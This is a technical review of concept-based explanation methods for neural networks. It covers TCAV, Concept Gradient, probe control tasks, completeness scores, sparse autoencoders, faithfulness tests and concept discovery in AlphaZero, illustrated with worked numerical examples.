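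The choice of the shortest step needs more justification. Bai and colleagues prove that any smooth way of turning concept values back into activations takes this step plus some movement that leaves the concept value unchanged. They set the extra movement to zero, reasoning that a change of colour shouldn't also change shape. But the extra movement can be part of the concept's real effect. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, adding stripes moved the activations by (1, 0), and the classifier's weights were proportional to (1, −0.8). With g(a) = a1 − 0.8a2, the shortest step that raises g by 1 is (0.61, −0.49). This step lowers the logit 0.5a1 + a2 by 0.18. Adding stripes also raises g by 1, but it raises the logit by 0.5. So even when g is allowed to curve, the direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction for adding it.

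Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a problem with a known answer. The inputs x0 and x1 ranged from −1.65 to 1.65, and the concepts were sin(0.54x0) and sin(0.92x1). The output was 0.36 times the first concept plus 0.23 times the second, so these weights are the true importances for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for concept vectors at three layers, which correspond to typical deviations of 0.06 and at least 0.19. Some of the gap may come from a difference in units, because TCAV's sensitivity measures the change per unit step in the activations, not per unit of the concept.

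### Recovering the attributes of birds

For real images, Bai and colleagues obtain g by copying the network and training the copy's later layers to predict concepts instead of classes. They retrain more and more layers, starting from the output, until concept accuracy stops improving.

They tested it on the same bird collection, with 112 attributes as concepts. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and measured recall at 30, the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would average 30/112, or about 0.27.

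| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Bai and colleagues treat the labelled attributes as the ground truth for importance. But the labels record what the bird looks like, so recall rewards a method for detecting which attributes are present, as the correlations for TCAR do. If a network recognised cardinals by their red feathers alone, a faithful method would rank the cardinal's other attributes low and lose recall. Conversely, a ranking that ignored the species classifier and used only the concept network's predictions would probably have high recall, since one version of the concept network predicted 97% of the labels correctly.

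Every photograph of a species also got the same attribute labels, which were set by a majority vote among annotators' labels for that species. A concept network can therefore predict the labels correctly by identifying the species and outputting its attributes, without using the parts of the photograph that show the beak or the wings.

When Bai and colleagues calculated the gradient for all the attributes jointly, recall at 30 fell from 0.98 to 0.31, barely better than a random ranking. They explain the difference with an example in which the output is y = x0 + x1 and the concepts are c0 = x0 and c1 = x0 + 0.1x1. Both concepts get an importance of about 1 when taken separately, but −9 and 10 when taken jointly, because y = −9c0 + 10c1. The joint calculation holds the other concepts constant, so it measures what c0 contributes once c1 is known. Bai and colleagues prefer the separate calculation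 because it agrees better with human labels. That is a reasonable choice for describing a bird, but the joint calculation comes closer to showing which attribute the network relies on, and its results bear little relation to the labels.

The result also depends on the concept network's starting weights. When Bai and colleagues calculated the gradients at the input layer, recall at 30 was 0.87 for a concept network that started as a copy of the bird classifier and 0.58 for one of the same design that started from general-purpose weights. The second network was also less accurate on the concepts, at 92% instead of 97%, which may account for part of the drop. But two networks can also predict the same attributes from different pixels, and then their gradients will disagree.

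A curved g can also be useful inside the model. In a concept bottleneck model, a linear concept layer followed by a linear class layer is equivalent to a single linear function. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that the concept values are then mathematically redundant, and inserts a small non-linear network to compute them. This prevents the two layers from reducing to one linear function, but it doesn't guarantee that the value labelled "striped" depends on stripes.

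### Taking a longer step

The gradient assumption is a separate matter, and Pfau and colleagues address it while keeping the single direction. Their method, RCAV, moves the activations a fixed distance α along v_C and runs the rest of the network again. The sensitivity is the change in the class probability p_k:

s(x) = p_k(f_l(x) + αv_C) − p_k(f_l(x))

A large step can reveal effects that a gradient misses. In the earlier example, the zebra logit stops rising at a1 = 1, so the gradient is zero for pictures with a1 = 3. A step of −2.5 takes a1 to 0.5 and lowers the logit from 1 to 0.5. A forward step would leave the logit unchanged, so the direction matters as well as the length. A very long step may produce activations that no real picture would.

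In the experiment on lymph node images, RCAV ranked images by their sensitivity to contrast much better than TCAV did. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to the gradient, but their results for different step sizes at the early layer suggest another explanation.

| Step size α | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
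| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

From α = 0.1 to α = 10, the average change grows in proportion to the step, as it would if the network were linear over this range. The smallest step closely approximates a gradient, yet it ordered 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV. Most of RCAV's advantage therefore probably comes from measuring the probability instead of the logit, and the longer step appears to add a smaller improvement. Pfau and colleagues also describe TCAV's sensitivity as a cosine similarity. If they calculated it that way, they discarded the length of the gradient, which is needed to compare images.

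Pfau and colleagues' second benchmark uses pictures of clothing with artificial textures. In the training set, T-shirts had spirals and other shirts had zigzags. To measure a network's true sensitivity, they blended a T-shirt's spirals slightly towards zigzags and recorded how the prediction changed. RCAV put 64% of pairs in the right order, though it found nothing at most of the layers. TCAV ordered 53% correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

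To find out why, they compared each image's activations before and after the change and looked for the single direction that best described all the shifts. The best direction reproduced the shifts with an accuracy of 24–44% for textures and 37–84% for contrast, depending on the layer. This tests the single direction more directly than classification accuracy does, because it measures what happens when the concept is added. The low accuracy for textures is a reason for caution with TCAV, whose standard example, stripes, is also a texture. However, an imperfect direction can still be useful. RCAV ordered 89% of the contrast pairs correctly at the layer where the accuracy was 37%.

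### What a strong classifier can add

Regions and concept networks fit more concepts than straight lines do, but they may also find concepts that the network doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer loses no information about its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success then reflects what the probe learned rather than how the network organises its activations.

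They tested this with probes that read the part of speech of each word, such as noun or adjective, from ELMo, an early language model. In a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

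| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but memorises random tags almost as well as real ones. It also mislabelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of "plural" and "name" separately and combined them itself. They compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as materials.

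The results don't show that analysts should always use linear probes. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probes were non-linear even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, so the simpler probes missed some of the information.

The bird attributes raise the same problem, with species in place of words. An equivalent control would give each species a random set of attributes and fit regions or concept networks to those. If they predicted the random attributes almost as well as the real ones, their accuracy would show mainly that the layer encodes species. Crabbé and van der Schaar's permutation test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffles labels among individual pictures, which breaks the link between species and attribute. A classifier that recognised species and looked up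 their attributes would therefore still pass.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes what control tasks measure. It argues that probing for a property is no different from learning the task, so analysts should use the best probe available. This is right if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a concept, since a weak probe underestimates it. But a layer never adds information, so by this measure no layer can be a better representation than the original photograph. The measure therefore doesn't tell people who study networks what they want to know. The paper itself suggests that probing may not be well grounded.

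*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes into account how much a probe has to learn. It measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to learn a list of 200 species needs more bits than one that learns a simple pattern, even if both are equally accurate. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls.

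Another objection is that random labels may be easy to read from the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examines a probe that prompts a language model instead of fitting a separate classifier to its activations. The probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the activations clearly identify each word, they contain most of what a probe needs to learn any labelling of words. A high score on random tags may therefore reflect the activations as well as the strength of the probe.

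Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a remedy for high accuracy that comes from the probe's own capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two control tasks to test probes on language models' step-by-step reasoning. The first gives all activations from the same position in the reasoning one random label, and the second shuffles the real labels among those activations. All 50 probes beat the second control, so their accuracy did not come from position alone. A similar test for birds would shuffle labels among photographs of one species, but this would change nothing with the labels Bai and colleagues used, because every photograph of a species has the same label.

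### Testing a concept on classes it was not fitted to

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that checking a flexible function against the network's output does not solve the problem. They study a method that re-encodes a network's activations, swaps part of the new code between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They prove that if the re-encoding can take any form, then for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some re-encoding makes the two match. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

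In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, language models with random weights couldn't work out who receives an object in a sentence, yet under non-linear re-encodings they matched an algorithm for that task 100% of the time. The match under linear re-encodings followed the model's actual ability more closely during training. The researchers take this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations, but say they can't justify that preference formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model of a non-linearly represented variable that affects the output.

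The flexible re-encodings failed on test sentences with names that were missing from the training sentences. Image analysts could run a similar test by fitting a concept to some classes and trying it on others. On the square, a density fitted to tigers, lions and cows gives 0.135 − 0.368, or −0.23, at the zebra, so it classifies zebras as plain. The full region gets zebras right only because its examples include them, and it amounts to a list of two animals. The analyst's function groups tigers with zebras, but the network's last layer cannot use that grouping, because its logits are linear functions and no linear function can be high for tigers and zebras but low for lions and cows.

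## Concepts and network activity that the mapping leaves out

A concept function can represent every concept on its list accurately and still leave out most of a layer's activity. A linear function from 512 activations to 20 concept values, for example, discards at least 492 dimensions. Two pictures whose activations differ only in those dimensions get the same 20 values, even if the network assigns them to different classes. Nonlinear functions have the same problem, except that the activations with the same concept values lie on curved surfaces.

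The ignored dimensions matter only if the network uses them. If a network has two classes and its logits are linear in the activations, its decision depends on a single direction, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. An analyst with one concept vector along that direction could safely ignore the other 511 dimensions. But if that direction is perpendicular to all 20 concept vectors, the decision can change while every concept value stays the same. With 1,000 classes, the logits can depend on all 512 dimensions.

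A network's activations don't always span every dimension of a layer. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). In one layer with 256 activations, the activations from 17,184 positions in human games spanned only 86 dimensions. Twenty concept values would still miss at least 66 of those 86 dimensions. In another layer, the positions spanned all 64 dimensions.

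If the logits are linear in a layer's activations, an analyst can directly measure what a set of concepts leaves out. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a method that approximates a class's weight vector by a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative weights. If the weight vector is (2, 1, 3) and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the best approximation is (2, 1, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 3), accounts for 9/14 of the weight vector's squared length, or about 64%. Earlier layers have no fixed weight vector for each class, so they require a different test.

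### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that works at any layer. They calculate an image's concept values, reconstruct the layer's activations from those values alone, and run the rest of the network on the reconstruction. If the values contain everything the network needs, its accuracy should not fall. The completeness score is

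completeness = (A_c − A_0) / (A_f − A_0)

where A_f is the original network's accuracy and A_0 is the accuracy of random guessing. A_c is the highest accuracy the network can reach on reconstructed activations:

A_c = max over r of P(y = the class k with the highest h_{l,k}(r(g(a))))

Here y is the image's true class, g(a) gives the concept values, and r is any function that turns these values back into activations. In practice, for r, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units and keep h_{l,k} fixed.

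Their g takes the dot product of every concept vector with the activations at each image position. A convolutional layer with a 7 × 7 grid and 512 channels has 49 positions, each with 512 activations. g then sets dot products below a threshold to zero, because a low value only indicates that the concept is absent, and scales each position's values to length 1.

Suppose a network sorts 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 2%, and reaches 70% on the reconstructed activations. The completeness score is (0.70 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.77. But the score compares accuracies, not individual predictions. If the network is right about 90% of the images both with and without the reconstruction, the score is 1, yet the two sets of predictions could differ on up to 20% of the images.

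A low completeness score can also be misleading. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the exclusive-or of three activations, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the first two are 1 and 0, the output is 1 when the third is 0 and 0 when the third is 1. Two of the three concepts therefore give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, and a completeness of 0. Adding the third raises completeness to 1, so an analyst who added concepts one at a time would see no progress until the last.

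TCAV can give a neutral score to a concept that affects the output. Suppose the output is a1 + a2 − 2a1a2, where each activation is 0 or 1. Its sensitivity to a1 is 1 − 2a2. Two inputs give an output of 1: (1, 0), where the sensitivity is 1, and (0, 1), where it is −1. The sensitivity is positive for only one of the two, so the TCAV score for a1 is a neutral 0.5. Even when ten concepts have high scores and each influences the prediction, a more important one may be missing from the list.

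### What the score measures for one concept

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived a simple formula for A_c when there is one yes-or-no concept and the network gives a yes-or-no answer. They replace the true class with the network's own answer, so the score measures how well the concept predicts the network. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let y be 1 or −1 for the network's answer. Then

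A_c = 1/2 + 1/2 × [ |E(y | c = 1)| P(c = 1) + |E(y | c = −1)| P(c = −1) ]

where E(y | c) is the average answer for images with that concept value. This is the accuracy of guessing the network's more common answer for each concept value.

Suppose 20% of the images show stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 5% of the others. The average answers are 0.8 and −0.9, so A_c = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94. The network answers "zebra" for 22% of all images, so always guessing "not zebra" would be right 78% of the time. With A_0 = 0.78, the completeness is 0.73. With A_0 = 0.5, it would be 0.88, and a concept unrelated to the answer would still score 0.56. The choice of baseline matters whenever one answer is much more common than the other.

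The formula depends only on how often the concept and the answer occur together. If the striped animals in the data all stand on grass and the others don't, "grass" gets the same score as "stripes", regardless of which one the network uses.

Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV measures whether it is necessary. Their proof for TCAV covers the average sensitivity at the last layer, not the fraction of positive sensitivities. To guarantee agreement to within 0.2, the proof also requires every input assigned to the class to have activations within about six degrees of the class's weight vector, a condition few real classes are likely to meet.

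### Sharing the credit among concepts

Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts with a measure called ConceptSHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. If we add m concepts in a random order, a concept's importance is the average rise in completeness when it joins the set:

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

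The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain concept i, and η is the completeness of a set.

For example, suppose "stripes" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "mane" alone has 0.4, and both together have 0.8. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their importance is the average, 0.5. The mane adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its importance is 0.3. The values always add up to the completeness of the full set. In the exclusive-or example with three concepts, each concept completes the set in a third of the orders, so it has an importance of 1/3. Two interchangeable concepts have equal importance because they split the credit, so an important property can look minor if the list includes several versions of it.

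Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that give high completeness. Their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and closeness between each vector and its nearest image patches, and penalises similarity between vectors. The researchers tested the method on artificial images with up to 15 shapes in random colours, where the labels depended on only five shapes. Twenty people looked at the patches closest to each discovered vector and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, which looks for directions of high variance, and 3.0 with ACE, a clustering method. The test conditions were favourable because the relevant concepts were clearly separate shapes and the researchers asked for exactly five.

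For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the search produced 53 distinct concepts. One represented grass and was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, so the method can find background cues that might be missing from a list of animal parts.

For film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, so this score corresponds to about 89% accuracy with the concepts alone. The patches were ten-word phrases. Adding five typical phrases from one of the negative concepts to every review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and adding phrases from the most positive concept raised it to 0.678. The completeness score is less impressive than it looks, because a network with two classes could in principle need only one direction. The four importance values should also add up to 0.97 but only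 reach 0.90, so they are presumably estimates.

### Finding concepts without a human list

Several other methods find concepts in the activations themselves. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) describe the main ones in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts images into segments of several sizes and groups segments with similar activations. An analyst who sees that a group consists mostly of wheels might name it "wheel".

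ACE assumes that a concept occupies a segment and forms a cluster, so it is likely to miss symmetry or overall lighting, which belong to the whole image. It also has to put a segment that is both red and striped into a single cluster. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConEx* that filling the area around a cut-out segment with a plain colour creates artificial edges, which affect the activations.

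ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation instead. They collect the activations of many patches in a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices, U and V, that have no negative entries and whose product UV is close to A. The rows of V are concept vectors, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch. For example, if the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), a patch with activations (3, 1) has two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. CRAFT repeats the factorisation at other layers to divide concepts into sub-concepts.

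In this scheme, concepts can only add to the activations, so a concept that lowers some of them can't be represented directly. The factorisation also favours directions with large variation, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose one activation has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, but the logit depends only on the second. A single concept vector fitted to reconstruct the activations will mostly follow the first.

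A sparse autoencoder can have more concept vectors than the layer has activations. From the activations a, it computes entries z = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then reconstructs the activations as Dz + d, where the columns of D are the concept vectors. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the size of the entries, so that few entries are nonzero at once. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used 8,192 entries for a layer with 768 activations at each image position, and the reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variance.

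Naming the entries was harder. Sharma inspected the 100 most strongly activated entries and chose eight that were easy to interpret. Some, such as "fuselage windows on business jets", had fairly clear meanings. Another responded to landing gear struts and various areas near the fuselage and engines, but only on one type of aircraft.

Sparse autoencoders also make assumptions about the form of a concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that these assumptions depend on how the encoder decides which entries are active. In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, an entry is active when the network's activations fall on one side of a flat boundary. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest entries, so they separate concepts by angle and assume that every concept needs the same number of entries. Hindupur and colleagues designed a fourth type, SpaDE, in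 which an entry's activity depends on how close the activations are to a stored point.

They first tested these types on clusters of points in two dimensions. They measured each entry's F1 score, which combines the share of a cluster's points that activate the entry with the share of the activating points that belong to the cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. SpaDE scored 1 on the second cluster. In another test, on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when more entries were active than the cluster had dimensions.

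SpaDE also had the clearest entries on photographs of ten kinds of object, with perfect F1 scores for several classes. The artificial tests suit it because they contain clusters, which a distance-based method should find. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE may split one concept into several special cases and don't present it as the best choice for every network.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved concept. A dictionary of directions uses a group of directions whose span contains the curve, while a dictionary of points places landmarks along it. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. Three directions, combined in non-negative amounts, can reach every point in the plane of the circle, but none of them has to represent a particular day. Seven landmarks could each represent one day.

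ConEx instead starts with words, using vision-language models to propose attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and to find them in the images. It then calculates a difference of means for each attribute. The list is readable, but it can't include a property that the models don't name. ConEx also favours attributes that cover the object itself. If a network recognises zebras partly by the savannah, this filter is likely to remove the savannah concept, which an auditor would want to know about.

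| Method | Assumed form of a concept | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | A cluster of image segments | Properties of the whole image |
| ICE, CRAFT | A direction with non-negative amounts | Concepts that lower activations; weakly varying directions |
| ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders | One side of a flat boundary | Clusters that no flat boundary isolates |
| TopK autoencoder | A range of angles and a fixed number of entries | Concepts that need more entries |
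| SpaDE | An area near stored points | Concepts that distance doesn't separate |
| ConEx | A named, visible attribute | Unnamed properties and background cues |

### When the stand-in model does the work

To test whether a list of discovered concepts explains a network, researchers often use a stand-in model that predicts the network's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a flexible stand-in can make a poor explanation look faithful. In their experiments, the stand-in used to measure completeness had about a million trainable weights. If those weights are needed to get from a stripes score of 0.8 to "zebra", the concept values alone don't explain the prediction.

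The main alternative is to delete important concepts and see how much the network's output changes. However, setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and may produce activations that no real image would.

Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which uses a stand-in that needs no training. The stand-in's logit for a class is the sum of the concept values, each multiplied by its importance in the explanation. If "stripes" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 4, and "mane" has a value of 1 and an importance of 1, the logit is 3. SURF then measures the average error over all the logits and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1.

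They checked the stand-ins on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs by object. The best possible explanation of its last layer is the layer's own weights, with their directions as concept vectors and their lengths as importances. They then randomised first the importances alone, then the vectors too. The table shows how often each stand-in predicted the same class as the network.

| Stand-in | Network's own weights | Random importances | Everything random |
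|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The completeness stand-in did far better with random vectors than with the network's own vectors. ICE's stand-in does not use importances, so randomising them had no effect. Random importances also hardly changed SURF's choice of class, but they raised its probability error from 0 to 0.86. Checking only whether the top class agrees would miss this error.

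The 97.6% agreement is strong evidence that a trained stand-in can extract predictions from meaningless vectors, but the result depends on how the stand-in is trained. A version trained to minimise a different error agreed with the network about 6% of the time in all three settings. The network's own weights scored low partly because the stand-in had to reconstruct the whole layer for each class from that class's concept alone, whereas Yeh and colleagues use all the concepts together. SURF scored perfectly because its formula is the same as that of a linear last layer.

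Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

CDISCO finds its vectors with a singular value decomposition. MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions instead of one. On a second task, predicting attributes of faces, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did much better than chance. On a third, estimating age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. ICE and CRAFT could not be applied to that network because it has negative activations.

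Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The scale of the importances may explain some of the error, but it can't explain all of it. If an explanation's importances are all ten times too small, the stand-in still ranks the classes correctly but assigns them nearly equal probabilities. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and aren't guaranteed to work as weights in a sum. But even for the sparse autoencoder, the rank correlation between the stand-in's class scores and the network's was only 0.37, and multiplying all the importances by the same number wouldn't change that.

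Another cause is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, use dogs and flowers to illustrate how the resulting concept vectors can differ from those the network uses to classify. Suppose dogs have average activations of (3, 1), flowers have (3, −1), and the dog logit equals the second activation, a2. A vector fitted to the dogs alone points along (3, 1), and a typical flower's value along it is 80% of a typical dog's. The vector describes dogs well but mostly represents what dogs and flowers have in common.

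Adding more concepts improved MCD and HU-MCD until the gains levelled off, but did little or nothing for CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP. SURF works only where the logits are linear in the activations, so it can't test explanations of earlier layers.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so it isn't surprising that they represent some human concepts. There is less reason to expect human concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game and plays better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether linear probes could read human chess concepts from its network.

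A formula could label these concepts exactly. McGrath and colleagues used the components of the position score from Stockfish 8, an older chess program that contains human knowledge, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted each probe to 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones. They repeated this at every layer and many stages of the network's training.

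The probes recovered many of the concepts at least partly. For many concepts, they did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their success on those concepts came from what the network had learned. Accuracy typically began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, accuracy increased with depth up to about the tenth of 20 blocks and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose the move or compute something outside their list of concepts.

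Some human concepts described the network's computation poorly. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's count of material, the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 positions where the probe's estimate was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture the black queen. The activations may have reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood. A probe's error can therefore be a sign that the network represents something more useful than the listed concept.

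An earlier version, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), ends by asking whether researchers could go beyond human knowledge and learn something new from the program.

### Teaching grandmasters an unnamed concept

Schut and colleagues tried to do this. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough for the stronger one to score about 68%. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a vector v that gave higher values to the continuation it preferred than to weaker ones:

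minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · a_t⁺ ≥ v · a_t⁻ at every step t

Here a_t⁺ and a_t⁻ are the activations along the preferred and weaker continuations. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Many such vectors are useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter checked whether directions from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the vector better than directions from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

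The evidence that the surviving concepts are new to people is indirect. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. But dimensions are not the same as concepts, and the comparison covers only positions that people reached in their games, so it may miss ideas that grandmasters understand but that rarely come up in play.

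In the teaching experiment, four grandmasters first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
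| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Each of them improved, but the study had no control group. The final puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect AlphaZero's general style of play rather than learning a particular concept. The experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero did have a control. The weaker version improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when it trained on the examples for a concept, which is better evidence that the examples for each concept had something in common.

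In one puzzle, most players would attack the black king with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They also report that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, so part of what the human list lacked may have been these combinations. They searched only for straight directions and acknowledge that they may have missed concepts with a different form.

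McGrath and colleagues' probes and this search illustrate a trade-off between ease of understanding and coverage. Anyone who plays chess can understand "both bishops", but a list of such concepts can't describe anything outside it. A discovered vector can represent something the list omits, but people may need many examples and an expert's judgement to understand it, and two experts may name it differently. A short list of human concepts is the better starting point for an audit with a specific question, such as whether a network uses a particular medical sign. A discovered list is more useful when searching for unknown shortcuts, even if many of its entries have no clear name.

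Human lists and discovery methods can also be combined. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar suggest calculating the completeness of a human list and adding concepts if the completeness is low. A discovery method could propose the additions, and people could then name them after looking at examples. The exclusive-or example is a reason to test the proposed concepts in groups, since one missing concept may appear worthless until another is added.

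## How the choice of examples, layer and image position changes the mapping

An analyst fits a concept function on one set of inputs and then applies it to another. Suppose the analyst wants to explain how a network classifies animals standing in grass, and uses flat texture swatches that fill the frame as examples of "striped" and ordinary photographs as the random set. One neuron, with activation a1, responds to parallel edges, and another, with activation a2, responds to any pattern that fills the frame. If (a1, a2) averages (1, 2) for the swatches and (0, 0) for the photographs, the difference of means is (1, 2), and a boundary halfway between the averages lies at a1 + 2a2 = 2.5.

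A zebra in grass produces (1, 0), which gives a value of 1, so the function classifies it as plain. A dotted swatch produces (0, 2), which gives a value of 4, so it counts as striped. If the analyst replaces the photographs with dotted swatches, the vector becomes (1, 0) and the boundary becomes a1 = 0.5. The zebra now counts as striped, but so does a brown horse in tall grass if the blades also activate the first neuron. None of the swatches showed grass, so the fitting did not penalize this mistake. Each function can still correctly classify new pictures of the kinds used to fit it.

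Neither function's output indicates that grass was absent from its examples. A linear function can even give its most extreme values where it has the fewest examples. With the vector (1, 2), a typical striped swatch gets a value of 5, while activations of (0, 10), far from every example, get 20.

### Steps that no image could take

TCAV has a similar problem when it moves the activations. Many layers end with a ReLU, so no image can produce a negative activation there. If an image's activations are (2, 0) and v_C is (0.89, −0.45), even the smallest step along v_C makes the second activation negative. The rest of the network still returns a logit at that point, but training never included such activations, so the logit may not make sense.

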